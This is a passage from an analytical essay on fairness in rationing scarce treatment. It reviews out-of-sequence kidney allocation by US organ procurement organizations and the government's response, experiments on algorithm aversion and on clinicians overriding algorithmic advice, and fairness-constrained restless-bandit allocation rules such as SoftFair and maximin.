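OPOs also abandoned the list order much sooner. In these pairs, the median place on the list at which they did so fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024, although a kidney commonly counts as hard to place only after about 100 refusals. These medians exaggerate the change. The 2020 figure comes from only 97 kidneys, and a center often declines for many of its patients at once, which can quickly use up many places. The median number of centers that had received an offer before the OPO abandoned the order fell only from 14 to 10.

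Recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well. After adjustment for differences between the recipients, the risk of death was 16% lower with the out-of-order kidney, but the margin of error runs from 30% lower to 2% higher. The results for how long the kidneys lasted were similar. So there is no sign that skipping down the list harmed the people who received these kidneys, despite almost five extra hours on ice, and no clear sign that centers used their freedom to get better results. But the benefit of a transplant also depends on how long the patient would have lived without it, which the study did not estimate. A patient who is not yet on dialysis might have lived for years.

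### What the pairs cannot show

One of a donor's two kidneys may have a cyst, an awkward artery or damage from removal that the other lacks, and the national records do not include these details. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to transplant, made up 58% of the out-of-order kidneys. The kidney itself therefore probably explains some of the departures, but a split of 58 to 42 leaves most of them unexplained.

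Yu and colleagues also argue that where the kidneys went counts against the claim that OPOs were only trying to save time. An OPO in a hurry should offer the second kidney to the center that has just accepted the first, but in 2024 only 14.8% of these kidneys went there. The rest were transplanted a median of 171 nautical miles from the donor, compared with 99 for those that went to the same center. But the first center may have turned down the second kidney. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons may not want to take the same risk twice, and Ashlagi and Roth point out that nobody records open offers that fail.

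The study's most important limitation is that it includes only transplanted kidneys. If an OPO followed the list for the second kidney and then discarded it, that donor is not among the pairs. The study therefore can't show how many of the out-of-order kidneys would have been discarded if the OPO had continued down the list.

### Do departures save organs?

Defenders of departing from the ranking argue that an organ deteriorates on ice while centers consider it. Ashlagi and Roth describe research showing that refusals because of time on ice become noticeably more common four hours after recovery. By then, an organ procurement organization with a kidney at risk of going unused has reached, on average, fewer than 17 of the country's more than 200 centers.

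Early refusals can also be a sign that a kidney will go unused. In the same research, the chance of this was 28% to begin with. It rose to 35% if one center had declined the kidney for several patients at once before recovery, and to 88% after five such refusals. A kidney can therefore be at high risk of going unused at 28th place on the list. But a refusal for a single patient lowered the chance to 12%, perhaps because surgeons consider the particular patient only after deciding that the kidney is usable.

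The timing of a switch determines how much good it can do. The first row of this table uses the rates above, and the second is invented.

| Of 100 kidneys | At the start | After five centers refuse for several patients each |
|---|---|---|
| Unused if the OPO keeps to the list | 28 | 88 |
| Unused if the OPO skips down the list | 20 | 60 |
| Saved by skipping | 8 | 28 |
| Transplanted either way, but into a different patient | 72 | 12 |

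An organ procurement organization (OPO) that departs from the ranking at the start saves 8 kidneys and redirects 72 away from patients who were next in line. If it waits for strong warning signs, it saves more than two kidneys for each one it redirects.

OPOs seem to have done some of both. In Liyanage and colleagues' study, centers had declined a third of the out-of-sequence kidneys at least 100 times before the switch, and the kidneys came more often from older donors and from donors with diabetes or high blood pressure. These look like attempts to keep hard-to-place kidneys from going unused. But 4.5% of the kidneys went out of sequence before anyone on the list had declined them. Among the pairs, when the switch came before 100th place, centers more often cited reasons related to the patient, such as a failed compatibility test, and less often cited reasons related to the donor. Refusals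 for patient-related reasons are weak evidence of whether the next patient could use the kidney.

Between 2020 and 2023, out-of-sequence kidney transplants increased from 342 to 2,927 while the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8%, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The OPTN uses the same trend to counter the argument that departing from the ranking saves many kidneys from being discarded. The trend is weak evidence against that argument because OPOs were also recovering many more kidneys of doubtful quality. That would increase both discards and attempts to place kidneys out of sequence, and discards might have risen even more without the out-of-sequence transplants.

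Comparing OPOs with one another avoids part of this problem. In *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the share of livers allocated out of sequence rose from 5% to 18% over those years and ranged from 2% to 39% between OPOs. OPOs that departed from the list more often did not get more organs from their donors. Centers that accepted more out-of-sequence livers also accepted more offers in general, but this may only mean that OPOs call the centers most likely to accept.

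Lungs are given out of order less often than kidneys. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) suggest that departing from the ranking may help place medically complex organs, but they also raise the concern that it worsens existing inequality.

The trend for kidneys then reversed. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, report that the out-of-sequence rate fell from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the following year. Meanwhile, the share of kidneys that were used rose from 66.9% to 71.5% for Black donors and from 70.1% to 72.1% for other donors. So OPOs departed from the list less often without wasting more kidneys. But the OPTN had just removed donors' race and hepatitis C from its index of kidney quality, which moved many kidneys into better categories, and OPOs were under new scrutiny. The Kidney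 Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, also reports that the discard rate fell in 2025, but so did the number of deceased donations. OPOs may have discarded fewer kidneys partly because they recovered fewer kidneys of doubtful quality.

Some departures from the ranking must save kidneys, since centers had refused many of these organs a hundred times. But the evidence does not suggest that most departures do, and the earliest ones are the hardest to defend.

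### The government steps in

HRSA began pressing the OPTN about out-of-order allocation in August 2024. The OPTN (2024) replied in September that it had known about the practice, and defended it as sometimes necessary to get an organ accepted.

On February 21, 2025, HRSA ordered the OPTN to address out-of-sequence allocation. Some people in the field had relied on a regulation about preventing organ waste to justify the practice. Government lawyers had concluded that the regulation does not allow OPOs to make offers out of sequence, and HRSA (2025) repeated that conclusion in June. The regulation covers a transplant center that already has an organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it.

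Deciding what to count took the next few months. The OPTN (2025) sent a plan in March. In May HRSA demanded a definition of out-of-sequence allocation precise enough to measure it, and received one in June. On August 27 the government launched a public dashboard, which HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes as a way for patients, clinicians and researchers to spot patterns. The dashboard showed that 15.2% of allocations in June were out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

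HRSA also sends each OPO a monthly report on its own record. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives the rates at the median OPO for the year to November 2025:

| Organ | Allocated out of sequence |
|---|---|
| All organs | 15.5% |
| Kidney | 18.5% |
| Liver | 16.1% |
| Lung | 10.7% |
| Heart | 4.9% |

In February 2026, patient groups objecting to a change in lung policy wrote that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had "largely resolved itself", in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026). The figures above make that claim look premature. It could be true only if the rate fell sharply toward the end of the year or afterwards.

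The official rates of out-of-order allocation may also be too low. In December 2025, HRSA (2025) described a kind of open offer in which a center accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. The OPO typically then changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the records show a refusal that never happened and no departure from the ranking. Doctors at Ubel's hospital did something similar when they recorded approvals that nobody had given. Some of the recent fall in the rates could come from changes in how OPOs record offers, although nobody has measured how much.

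A working group of the OPTN set out to replace informal departures with written rules. In January 2026, its main idea was an expedited pathway for kidneys, with set criteria for which kidneys qualify and time limits for decisions (OPTN, 2026). Several centers would consider a kidney at once, and if more than one accepted, it would go to the patient highest on the match run. Ashlagi and Roth propose much the same, and also suggest recalculating the list after each refusal so that an offer based on new information would not skip anyone. But surgeons would spend time assessing kidneys that then go to another center. Britain's fast track already works similarly, but with only 12 centers.

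The working group sent draft proposals to HRSA and was reviewing the agency's comments by the OPTN's February 2026 meeting. In March it began planning how to carry out the proposals (OPTN 2026). In April, the OPTN (2026) reported that the group had developed criteria for the kidney pathway and a standard definition of an offer, which must leave an electronic record. It also reported that departures had fallen since 2025. Several other parts were still in development or on hold, some because they needed major changes to the computer system.

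OPOs are still under pressure. In October 2026 a Florida judge allowed a new federal rule intended to remove poorly performing OPOs, and Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* warns of more turmoil. If OPOs fear losing their contracts over unused kidneys, they will still be tempted to call a center they know will accept the kidney.

### Why practitioners left the list

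Herlihy and colleagues expected practitioners to abandon a ranking because it was unfair and replace it with equal turns. But the ranking that American organ procurement organizations abandoned was already much like a queue, and its replacement was probably less equal.

There is little sign that OPOs departed from the ranking because they objected to it. Out-of-sequence placements rose after the lists became more complicated and the pressure to place organs grew. Under the same national rules, the share of kidneys that OPOs placed out of sequence ranged from 0% to 43%, and five OPOs made 29% of all such placements. This looks more like local habit than a shared ethical objection. But none of these studies asked OPO staff for their reasons, and the codes in the records are little help because by 2024 the most common category of refusal before a switch to out-of-sequence placement was "other".

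Relationships between organizations seem to matter too. In an interview in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, Yu (2026) said that certain OPOs and centers often work together even when they are far apart. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon and co-author of the paired-kidney study, said in the same interview that workarounds are "almost inevitable" when the pressures on these organizations do not match their shared goals. ConsultantLive (2025) reports a similar pattern for livers, with certain centers regularly receiving skipped organs over long distances. An OPO that needs to place a kidney quickly has an obvious reason to call a surgeon who accepted the last one, but a patient's chance of a kidney then depends on whether the OPO calls their center.

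Doctors use their judgment about patients once a center has an open offer. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied 498 kidney recipients at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of whom received out-of-sequence kidneys. These 89 were about four years older than the others, had waited an average of 996 days rather than 1,399, and were less likely to have immune systems primed to reject a kidney. Parajuli and colleagues explain this as an attempt to match kidneys that need a quick decision to patients with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. An older patient, for example, does not need a kidney to last as long.

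That reason is medical and closer to maximizing benefit than to favoritism. The Wisconsin study found no significant difference by race or sex, though with 89 patients it could easily have missed one. Women received 29% of the out-of-sequence kidneys and 36% of the others, a gap almost as large as in the national pairs. Even if every choice was medically sound, the center chose only among its own patients. Jesse Schold, a co-author of the national study, told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that such choices leave room for bias because no transparent policy governs them. He also said it was debatable whether the differences between recipients were clinically appropriate.

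A minimum guarantee produces more health only if practitioners would otherwise abandon the ranking often enough. Only departures that a fairer rule would prevent should count toward that threshold, not all the kidneys that went out of sequence in 2024. A guarantee would not help an OPO that is running out of time, though a faster list might.

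## Experiments on following algorithms: aversion, trust and justified overrides

Researchers can tell from kidney records when an organization departed from the ranking, but rarely why. In an experiment, they can control what people know about an algorithm and find out what makes people reject it. Psychologists have run many such experiments, mostly on predictions rather than on decisions about who gets treatment.

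Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm even when the algorithm performs better. Herlihy and colleagues rely on research into this aversion to claim that clinicians would fall back on an equal rule. Whether the research supports that claim depends on what people in the experiments rejected and what they chose instead.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the phenomenon its name and reported five studies with nearly 2,400 people. In three of them, participants played business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts.

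The first study, with 361 people, had three steps:

1. The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and then learned the right answers. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the last group skipped the practice.
2. All participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten.
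3. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's true position.

In the admissions studies, people's forecasting errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Judging by the reported test statistics, seeing both the model's forecasts and their own lowered the share who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points. Seeing their own mistakes did not put participants off their own forecasts in the same way.

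In two more studies, people recruited online guessed how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing both sets of forecasts still made people less likely to choose the model, but in the larger study the drop was only about 15 percentage points. The drop may have been smaller partly because people respond to how good the model is, although these participants also differed from those in the laboratory.

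Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. People may have expected too much of it. In the larger airline study, participants with no practice expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. High expectations can't fully explain why people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, though. Even among people who thought the model would get more ranks exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had watched it chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

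These participants were mostly students and online workers, not clinicians. They had a few dollars at stake, and nobody went without anything because of their choices. They also learned the right answer after each practice forecast, which clinicians never do. A nurse can see that a patient she did not call has become worse, but not whether a call would have helped. If 5% of the 80 patients she does not call each day get worse, she sees four apparent mistakes a day even when the ranking is perfect. Clinicians could therefore lose confidence in a benefit ranking faster than its real errors justify, though nobody has tested this.

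Most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, so the paper also does not show that people avoid algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers often cite the paper for this broader claim. They report a preference for algorithmic over human judgment, which they call algorithm appreciation.

### Letting people make small changes

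People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change some of its results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' scores on a math test. They told participants that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between their own forecasts and the model's, under different rules for how they could change the model's.

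| What participants could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Laboratory study, 288 people** | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Online study, 816 people** | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

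A limit of 2 percentiles worked almost as well as a limit of 10. Participants changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to, and those with a 2-percentile limit changed them by 1.3 percentiles on average. Participants who could adjust forecasts also made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

In a third study, 818 participants first made a round of forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, then learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to use it in the next round. Allowing changes therefore still helped after participants learned that the forecasts contained errors, which had put people off in the earlier studies.

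*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) includes a desire for agency among the causes of aversion. The results fit this, since a 2-point change can hardly correct a 17.5-point error. People seem to want some say in the outcome, even if it makes little difference.

A clinic cannot adjust a yes-or-no decision by 2 points, so the closest equivalent is the group that could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. A supplementary study found that the exact number people could overrule also made little difference. A clinic could let a nurse replace 2 of the 20 names on each day's list. Even if both replacements gained nothing, the clinic would lose only what the two original calls would have achieved.

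This example assumes that clinicians would behave like the online participants, and that everyone who rejected the ranking would switch to round-robin, which kept 57% of the benefit in the breathing-therapy simulation. If 47% followed a fixed ranking, the clinic would keep 77% of the benefit on average. If 70% followed an adjustable ranking, their changes could reduce the ranking's benefit by up to 14% before the clinic did worse than with the fixed one. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, since the 47% and 70% come from people predicting math scores.

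### When more is at stake

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that people were more averse to algorithms when a mistake could be fatal. They had expected people to set aside their aversion in such cases.

They asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that offers a service. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide it, knowing that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students earned €4 if the provider they chose succeeded. The odds and the pay were the same for everyone, but the service varied.

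| Service | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|
| Assessing criminal case files | 55% |
| Driving passengers | 48% |
| Reading MRI scans | 46% |
| Choosing recipes | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 24% |

Overall, 49% chose the experts for the three services with potentially serious consequences, compared with 29% for the other three (p = 0.014). Each extra point on a 0-to-10 seriousness scale lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by about 4 percentage points (margin of error from 0.5 to 7 points).

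The study is small, with 22 to 25 students per service, and the services differ in more than seriousness. For example, weather forecasters already rely on computers, while judging a criminal case raises moral questions. Choosing the experts cost a student only 40 cents on average, so someone who thought it wrong to leave a criminal case to software could easily act on that belief and would count as averse. Filiz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error made no difference to people's reactions.

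Larger reviews suggest that the average preference for humans is modest and depends on the task. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations against AI, which means that a random person's rating of a human would be higher than another person's rating of an AI about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that this resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

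*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain why some studies find that people are averse to AI and others find that they prefer it. It combines more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need to be personal. For example, they tend to prefer an algorithm for forecasting a product's sales.

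A treatment ranking could easily fail the second condition. Clinicians who think each patient deserves individual consideration may dislike it no matter how accurate it is. Similarly, most people in the British liver survey expected an algorithm to neglect the details of individual cases.

### How clinicians respond to advice

The best evidence from clinicians suggests the opposite. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) studied 283 palliative care workers, mostly in Britain, including 138 doctors and 116 nurses. Participants read summaries of five patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks. They then received advice and could revise their estimates.

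Everyone got the same advice, which came from a prognostic algorithm. But the researchers told half the participants, chosen at random, that it came from another clinician. To measure its influence, they calculated how far people moved toward it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A nurse who starts at 40%, receives advice of 80% and ends at 50% has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, so the weight given to it is 0.25. The average weight was 0.44 when clinicians thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they thought it came from a colleague. The difference between the unrounded averages was about 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.18. Doctors gave less weight than nurses to both kinds of advice, but both professions gave more weight to advice they thought came from an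 algorithm.

This is good evidence that clinicians do not automatically distrust algorithms, but it does not show that they would follow one completely, since on average they moved less than halfway toward its advice. The comparison may also have favored the algorithm, because the researchers told one group that the algorithm had been as accurate as a doctor or a nurse, and told the other group only that the advice came from someone in a different profession. Participants never found out whether the advice was right, so the study did not test how clinicians respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

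*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups of 46 people recruited online, who were not clinicians. They looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The first group took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labeled as AI than to advice labeled as coming from other participants. The second group took 47 milliseconds longer for AI than for radiologists.

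Van Maanen and colleagues explained the delay with a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. People seemed to demand slightly more evidence before accepting or rejecting AI advice, but this hardly changed their decisions. The first group agreed with both sources about equally often. In the second group, the clearest difference was for correct advice that a bone was not broken, which 92% accepted from radiologists and 88% from AI. The tendency to agree with any advice was 5 to 30 times as strong as the extra caution about AI.

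Clinicians reject good advice in some studies. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for signs of disease in the esophagus made more correct choices with AI's help, but they disregarded its correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust it. Rejecting correct advice could reflect aversion, or confidence in their own skill that was generally justified but misplaced in these cases. Among the palliative care clinicians, by contrast, years of experience made no clear difference to the preference for the algorithm.

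Many clinicians also don't use algorithms in their everyday work. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. The rest were not necessarily averse to algorithms, since some may never have had a suitable one.

Newer trials also mostly concern diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate*, for example, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to use AI for a first or a second opinion on a patient's diagnosis. A doctor can accept a diagnosis without taking anything away from another patient.

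### When overriding the algorithm is right

A person who overrides an algorithm may have information that the algorithm lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software error in Pennsylvania to study this.

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, workers answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which uses hundreds of details from public records to predict whether a child will be the subject of another call or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

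For a time the software miscalculated some scores, in part because a fault made it treat some entries in a family's records as zero. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. They studied 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced the tool, leaving out those where workers had no choice.

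| Score shown to the worker | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, when the score was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate a family with a middling score when the score should have been higher. Their suspicions were often right, since more than half of the families with these underestimated scores received services after an investigation, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. However, the social workers who investigated may have relied on some of the same information as the workers who chose to investigate, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

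The workers took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory if it had worked correctly. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls. They followed the score more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which is how people should use an imperfect tool.

They could do this because they heard the call themselves and could still look up the family's correct history in the original records. They had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer workers might not do as well.

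The workers still investigated 57% of the calls that the software had marked as mandatory by mistake, only 9 percentage points below the rate for all mandatory calls. Some of this could be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. But the correct score for many of these calls may have been high anyway, and the need for a supervisor's approval discouraged overrides.

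The study shows why a count of overrides is a poor measure of algorithm aversion. Workers declined about a third of the calls marked as mandatory, but they did not override correct and incorrect recommendations equally often, which they would have done if they simply disliked algorithms. To tell whether overrides are harmful, researchers need to know what would have happened if people had followed the recommendation.

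This is also the only one of these studies in which people were allocating a scarce service. Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county investigated as many as it could. But an investigation differs from a treatment because many families do not want one, and the tool ranked families by risk rather than by how much an investigation would help.

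### Three reasons to reject a recommendation

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that trusting a tool differs from following it when the tool's goal leaves out something that matters to the decision. A worker can believe a risk score and still decline to investigate because another agency visited the family last week. Similarly, a nurse can trust a list of 20 patients to call and still choose not to call some of them.

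| Why she rejects a name on the list | What she might say | What could change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| She distrusts the prediction | "It was wrong about the last patient like him." | Evidence that the ranking is accurate |
| She knows something the model does not | "His daughter has just moved in to help him." | A way to add the information |
| She disagrees with the goal | "He would gain more, but she has never had a call." | A different allocation rule |

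We can separate these reasons by imagining that the predictions are perfect and include everything the nurse knows. She would then have no reason to distrust them and nothing to add, but she might still think it wrong to call one patient every day and another never. More accurate predictions might even strengthen this objection, because she could no longer hope that the neglected patient would have gained nothing from a call.

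Most experiments test only distrust of the prediction. In the admissions task, the model and the participants used the same facts, and accuracy was the goal for both, so nobody could have rejected the model for accurately predicting the wrong thing. In the German study, the algorithm and the experts offered the same service, and in the palliative care trial, both sources of advice estimated the same chance of survival. The child-welfare study mainly tests whether people can use knowledge that the model lacks.

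A clinician who refuses to leave a patient untreated disagrees with the algorithm's goal. The closest experiment is by Utz, Wolfers and Göritz (2021), who found, according to Filiz and colleagues, that people had little wish to use an algorithm to distribute ventilators among COVID-19 patients. It also mattered whether participants imagined making the decision or being affected by it, unlike in the study's other two scenarios.

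Even this experiment was about whether a human or an algorithm should decide. People can dislike having a computer allocate ventilators and still want doctors to give the ventilators to the patients who would benefit most. In the international vaccine survey, people preferred having independent doctors choose recipients by benefit to holding a lottery. Researchers would have to vary the decision-maker and the rule separately to find out whether people object to the algorithm or to the rule it follows.

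### Whether clinicians would turn to round-robin

The experiments support part of the argument about clinicians. People who see an algorithm make mistakes can stop using it even when it is better than they are and abandoning it leaves them worse off. This is well established for students and online workers making forecasts. It is less clear whether clinicians react the same way, since they gave more weight to an algorithm in one trial and often disregarded correct advice in another.

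The experiments give little support to the claim that clinicians would then choose round-robin. In the admissions studies, people who rejected the model used their own forecasts or another participant's, and in the German study they hired experts. None of these studies offered an equal-turn rule, and people who used their own judgment were still trying to get the best result. By analogy, a clinician who distrusts a benefit ranking would decide for herself who will benefit, as some of the doctors who rationed dialysis did.

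Distrust could still lead to round-robin in some cases. A clinician who thinks that neither she nor the software can predict who will benefit has a good reason to give everyone a turn. If she is right, her patients as a group lose no health when she abandons the ranking, and if not, evidence that the ranking is accurate might persuade her to return to it.

The experiments also cannot show how often clinicians would abandon a ranking, which is needed to work out whether a minimum guarantee gains more benefit than it loses. The drops of 40 and 15 percentage points measure how seeing mistakes changed a single choice, which covered either ten forecasts or one. A nurse makes a new decision every day and can follow the list for 18 patients while replacing two. If the replacements reflect what she knows about those patients, they may increase the total benefit.

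In a more direct test, researchers would tell clinicians that a ranking is accurate and show them which patients it leaves out. Clinicians could then keep the ranking, replace some names or choose another rule, such as equal turns or the sickest first. If they rejected the ranking, distrust of its predictions would probably not be the reason, and the rule they chose instead would show whether equal turns is the right comparison.

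## Building fairness into the rule: what it costs and whether it wins acceptance

A clinician who rejects a ranking because of the patients it leaves out might accept a rule with a different goal. ProbFair gives every patient a minimum chance of treatment, and researchers have proposed several other ways to make an allocation rule fairer. Each offers patients something different, so a clinician could welcome one and dislike another.

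### A better chance for patients who gain more

With 20 places, a benefit ranking treats the patient in 20th place and not the one in 21st, even if they would gain almost the same amount. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, soften this cut-off by drawing names at random, with better odds for patients who gain more. Under their rule, SoftFair, patient $i$ has this chance of being the first name drawn:

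$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{c\lambda_i}}{\sum_j e^{c\lambda_j}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the expected gain, now and later, from treating the patient today, and the clinic chooses the number $c$. Suppose treatment would give one patient an extra well day and another patient half a day. If $c$ is 2, the first patient has a 73% chance of being picked ahead of the second. If $c$ is 10, the chance is 99%. A value near zero makes the rule an equal lottery, and a very large one turns it back into a ranking by expected gain.

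The SoftFair test used 100 simulated sleep apnea patients and the same model of CPAP use as Herlihy and colleagues, with 10 treatments per period for 80 periods. The last column of the table converts the paper's measure of evenness into the number of patients who could have shared the treatments equally.

| Rule | Share of benefit kept | As even as equal shares among |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by immediate gain | 98% | 14 patients |
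| SoftFair | 93% | 72 patients |
| Draw weighted by immediate gain | 83% | 90 patients |
| Equal lottery | 79% | 96 patients |

SoftFair lost a third as much benefit as an equal lottery and still spread treatment widely. However, the margins of error are wide, at about 8 points for SoftFair and 13 for the lottery. The patients in this comparison also differed little from one another, so even the lottery lost little benefit. In ProbFair's main experiment, where patients differed more, random choice kept only 50% of the benefit.

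SoftFair guarantees patients little. It must never favor one patient over another who would gain more, but an ordinary benefit ranking also meets that requirement. Treatment is more even because the clinic chooses a small $c$, and no patient is guaranteed a minimum chance of treatment. The proof that SoftFair comes close to the best possible result is of little help here, because its limit on the loss grows without bound as the discounting of future health disappears, and the experiments used no discounting.

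Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024) propose in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* that each patient's chance of treatment should be proportional to their "merit". Merit depends on the patient's gain from treatment, which is how much more of the time they would be well with constant treatment than with none. It can be any positive function of the gain that never falls as the gain rises, and their experiments use $e^{3 \times \text{gain}}$. For the two invented patients in the breathing-therapy section, the gain is 0.66 for A and 0.17 for B. With this formula, A would get 81% of the treatments and B 19%, and together they would keep about 91% of the benefit.

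However, someone has to choose the 3. If it were 10, B would get less than 1% of the treatments, and the allocation would still be "in proportion to merit".

Their method also has to learn how patients respond while it runs. They ran it for 2 million periods, which would take more than 5,000 years at one period a day. They measured how far patients' chances were from the ideal ones but not how much health was lost under the rule, so that loss can't be compared with SoftFair's.

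### A guaranteed number of treatments

Patients might prefer a guarantee they can check. In their other 2022 paper, Li and Varakantham guarantee each patient two treatments within a fixed number of periods. With 100 patients and 10 treatments per period, their rule did better than random choice and a ranking by immediate gain when the window was 30 periods or longer. A 15-period window greatly reduced the benefit. Taken literally, though, the 15-period guarantee is impossible, because it needs 200 treatments and only 150 are available. A 20-period window would use every available treatment.

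Wang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, present a rule that guarantees each patient a minimum share of periods with treatment over the long run, when the planner doesn't know in advance how patients will respond. They prove that, with high probability, the average loss of benefit per period and the average shortfall from the guarantee both shrink toward zero as the system learns. Early on, patients may therefore get less treatment than the guaranteed minimum.

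### More equal results between groups

Equal access can leave people with very unequal health. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the example of a program that lends blood-sugar monitors to people with diabetes. One group improves quickly with a monitor, a second improves more slowly, and a third improves with or without one. A rule that maximizes benefit sends the monitors to the first group, while an equal-access rule wastes some on the third. To reach the same level of health, patients in the second group need monitors for about twice as long as similar patients in the first.

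Killian and colleagues study two fairness goals. The maximin goal is to maximize the worst-off group's average result. The Nash welfare goal is to maximize the product of the groups' results, which favors treatment where it brings the largest proportional improvement.

In an example from the paper, two groups share two units of treatment. With $b$ units, the first group scores $2b + 1$ and the second scores $4(b + 1)$.

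| Goal | Units for each group | Scores | Total | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 100% |
| Nash welfare | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 75% |
| Maximin | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 50% |

Maximin works badly when the worst-off group hardly responds to treatment, because that group can receive every treatment and still be the worst off. In one simulation of 100 artificial patients in five groups, with 20 treatments per period, maximin and the Nash rule both made results at least ten times more equal than the Whittle rule did, with almost no loss in total benefit. With 33 treatments, however, maximin gave many to two groups that gained little, while the Nash rule continued to favor the groups that responded.

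Another simulation had 200 mothers in a phone-message program and 60 interventions per week. The fairer rules lost at most 15% of efficiency and made results two to four times more equal. In the diabetes simulation, with six groups defined by age and sex, Killian and colleagues found rules that kept 90% of the largest possible gain and were three times more balanced. They also included a rule that gives priority to patients with high blood sugar who have waited longest since their last intervention. This rule, which they call a rough proxy for current practice, combines taking turns with treating the sickest.

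These rules make groups more equal, but not the patients within each group. Each group's treatments still go to its patients with the highest Whittle scores, so a patient in a group that is doing well may never get any. Sood and colleagues make the same criticism. A nurse who objects to never calling a particular patient would object to these rules for the same reason.

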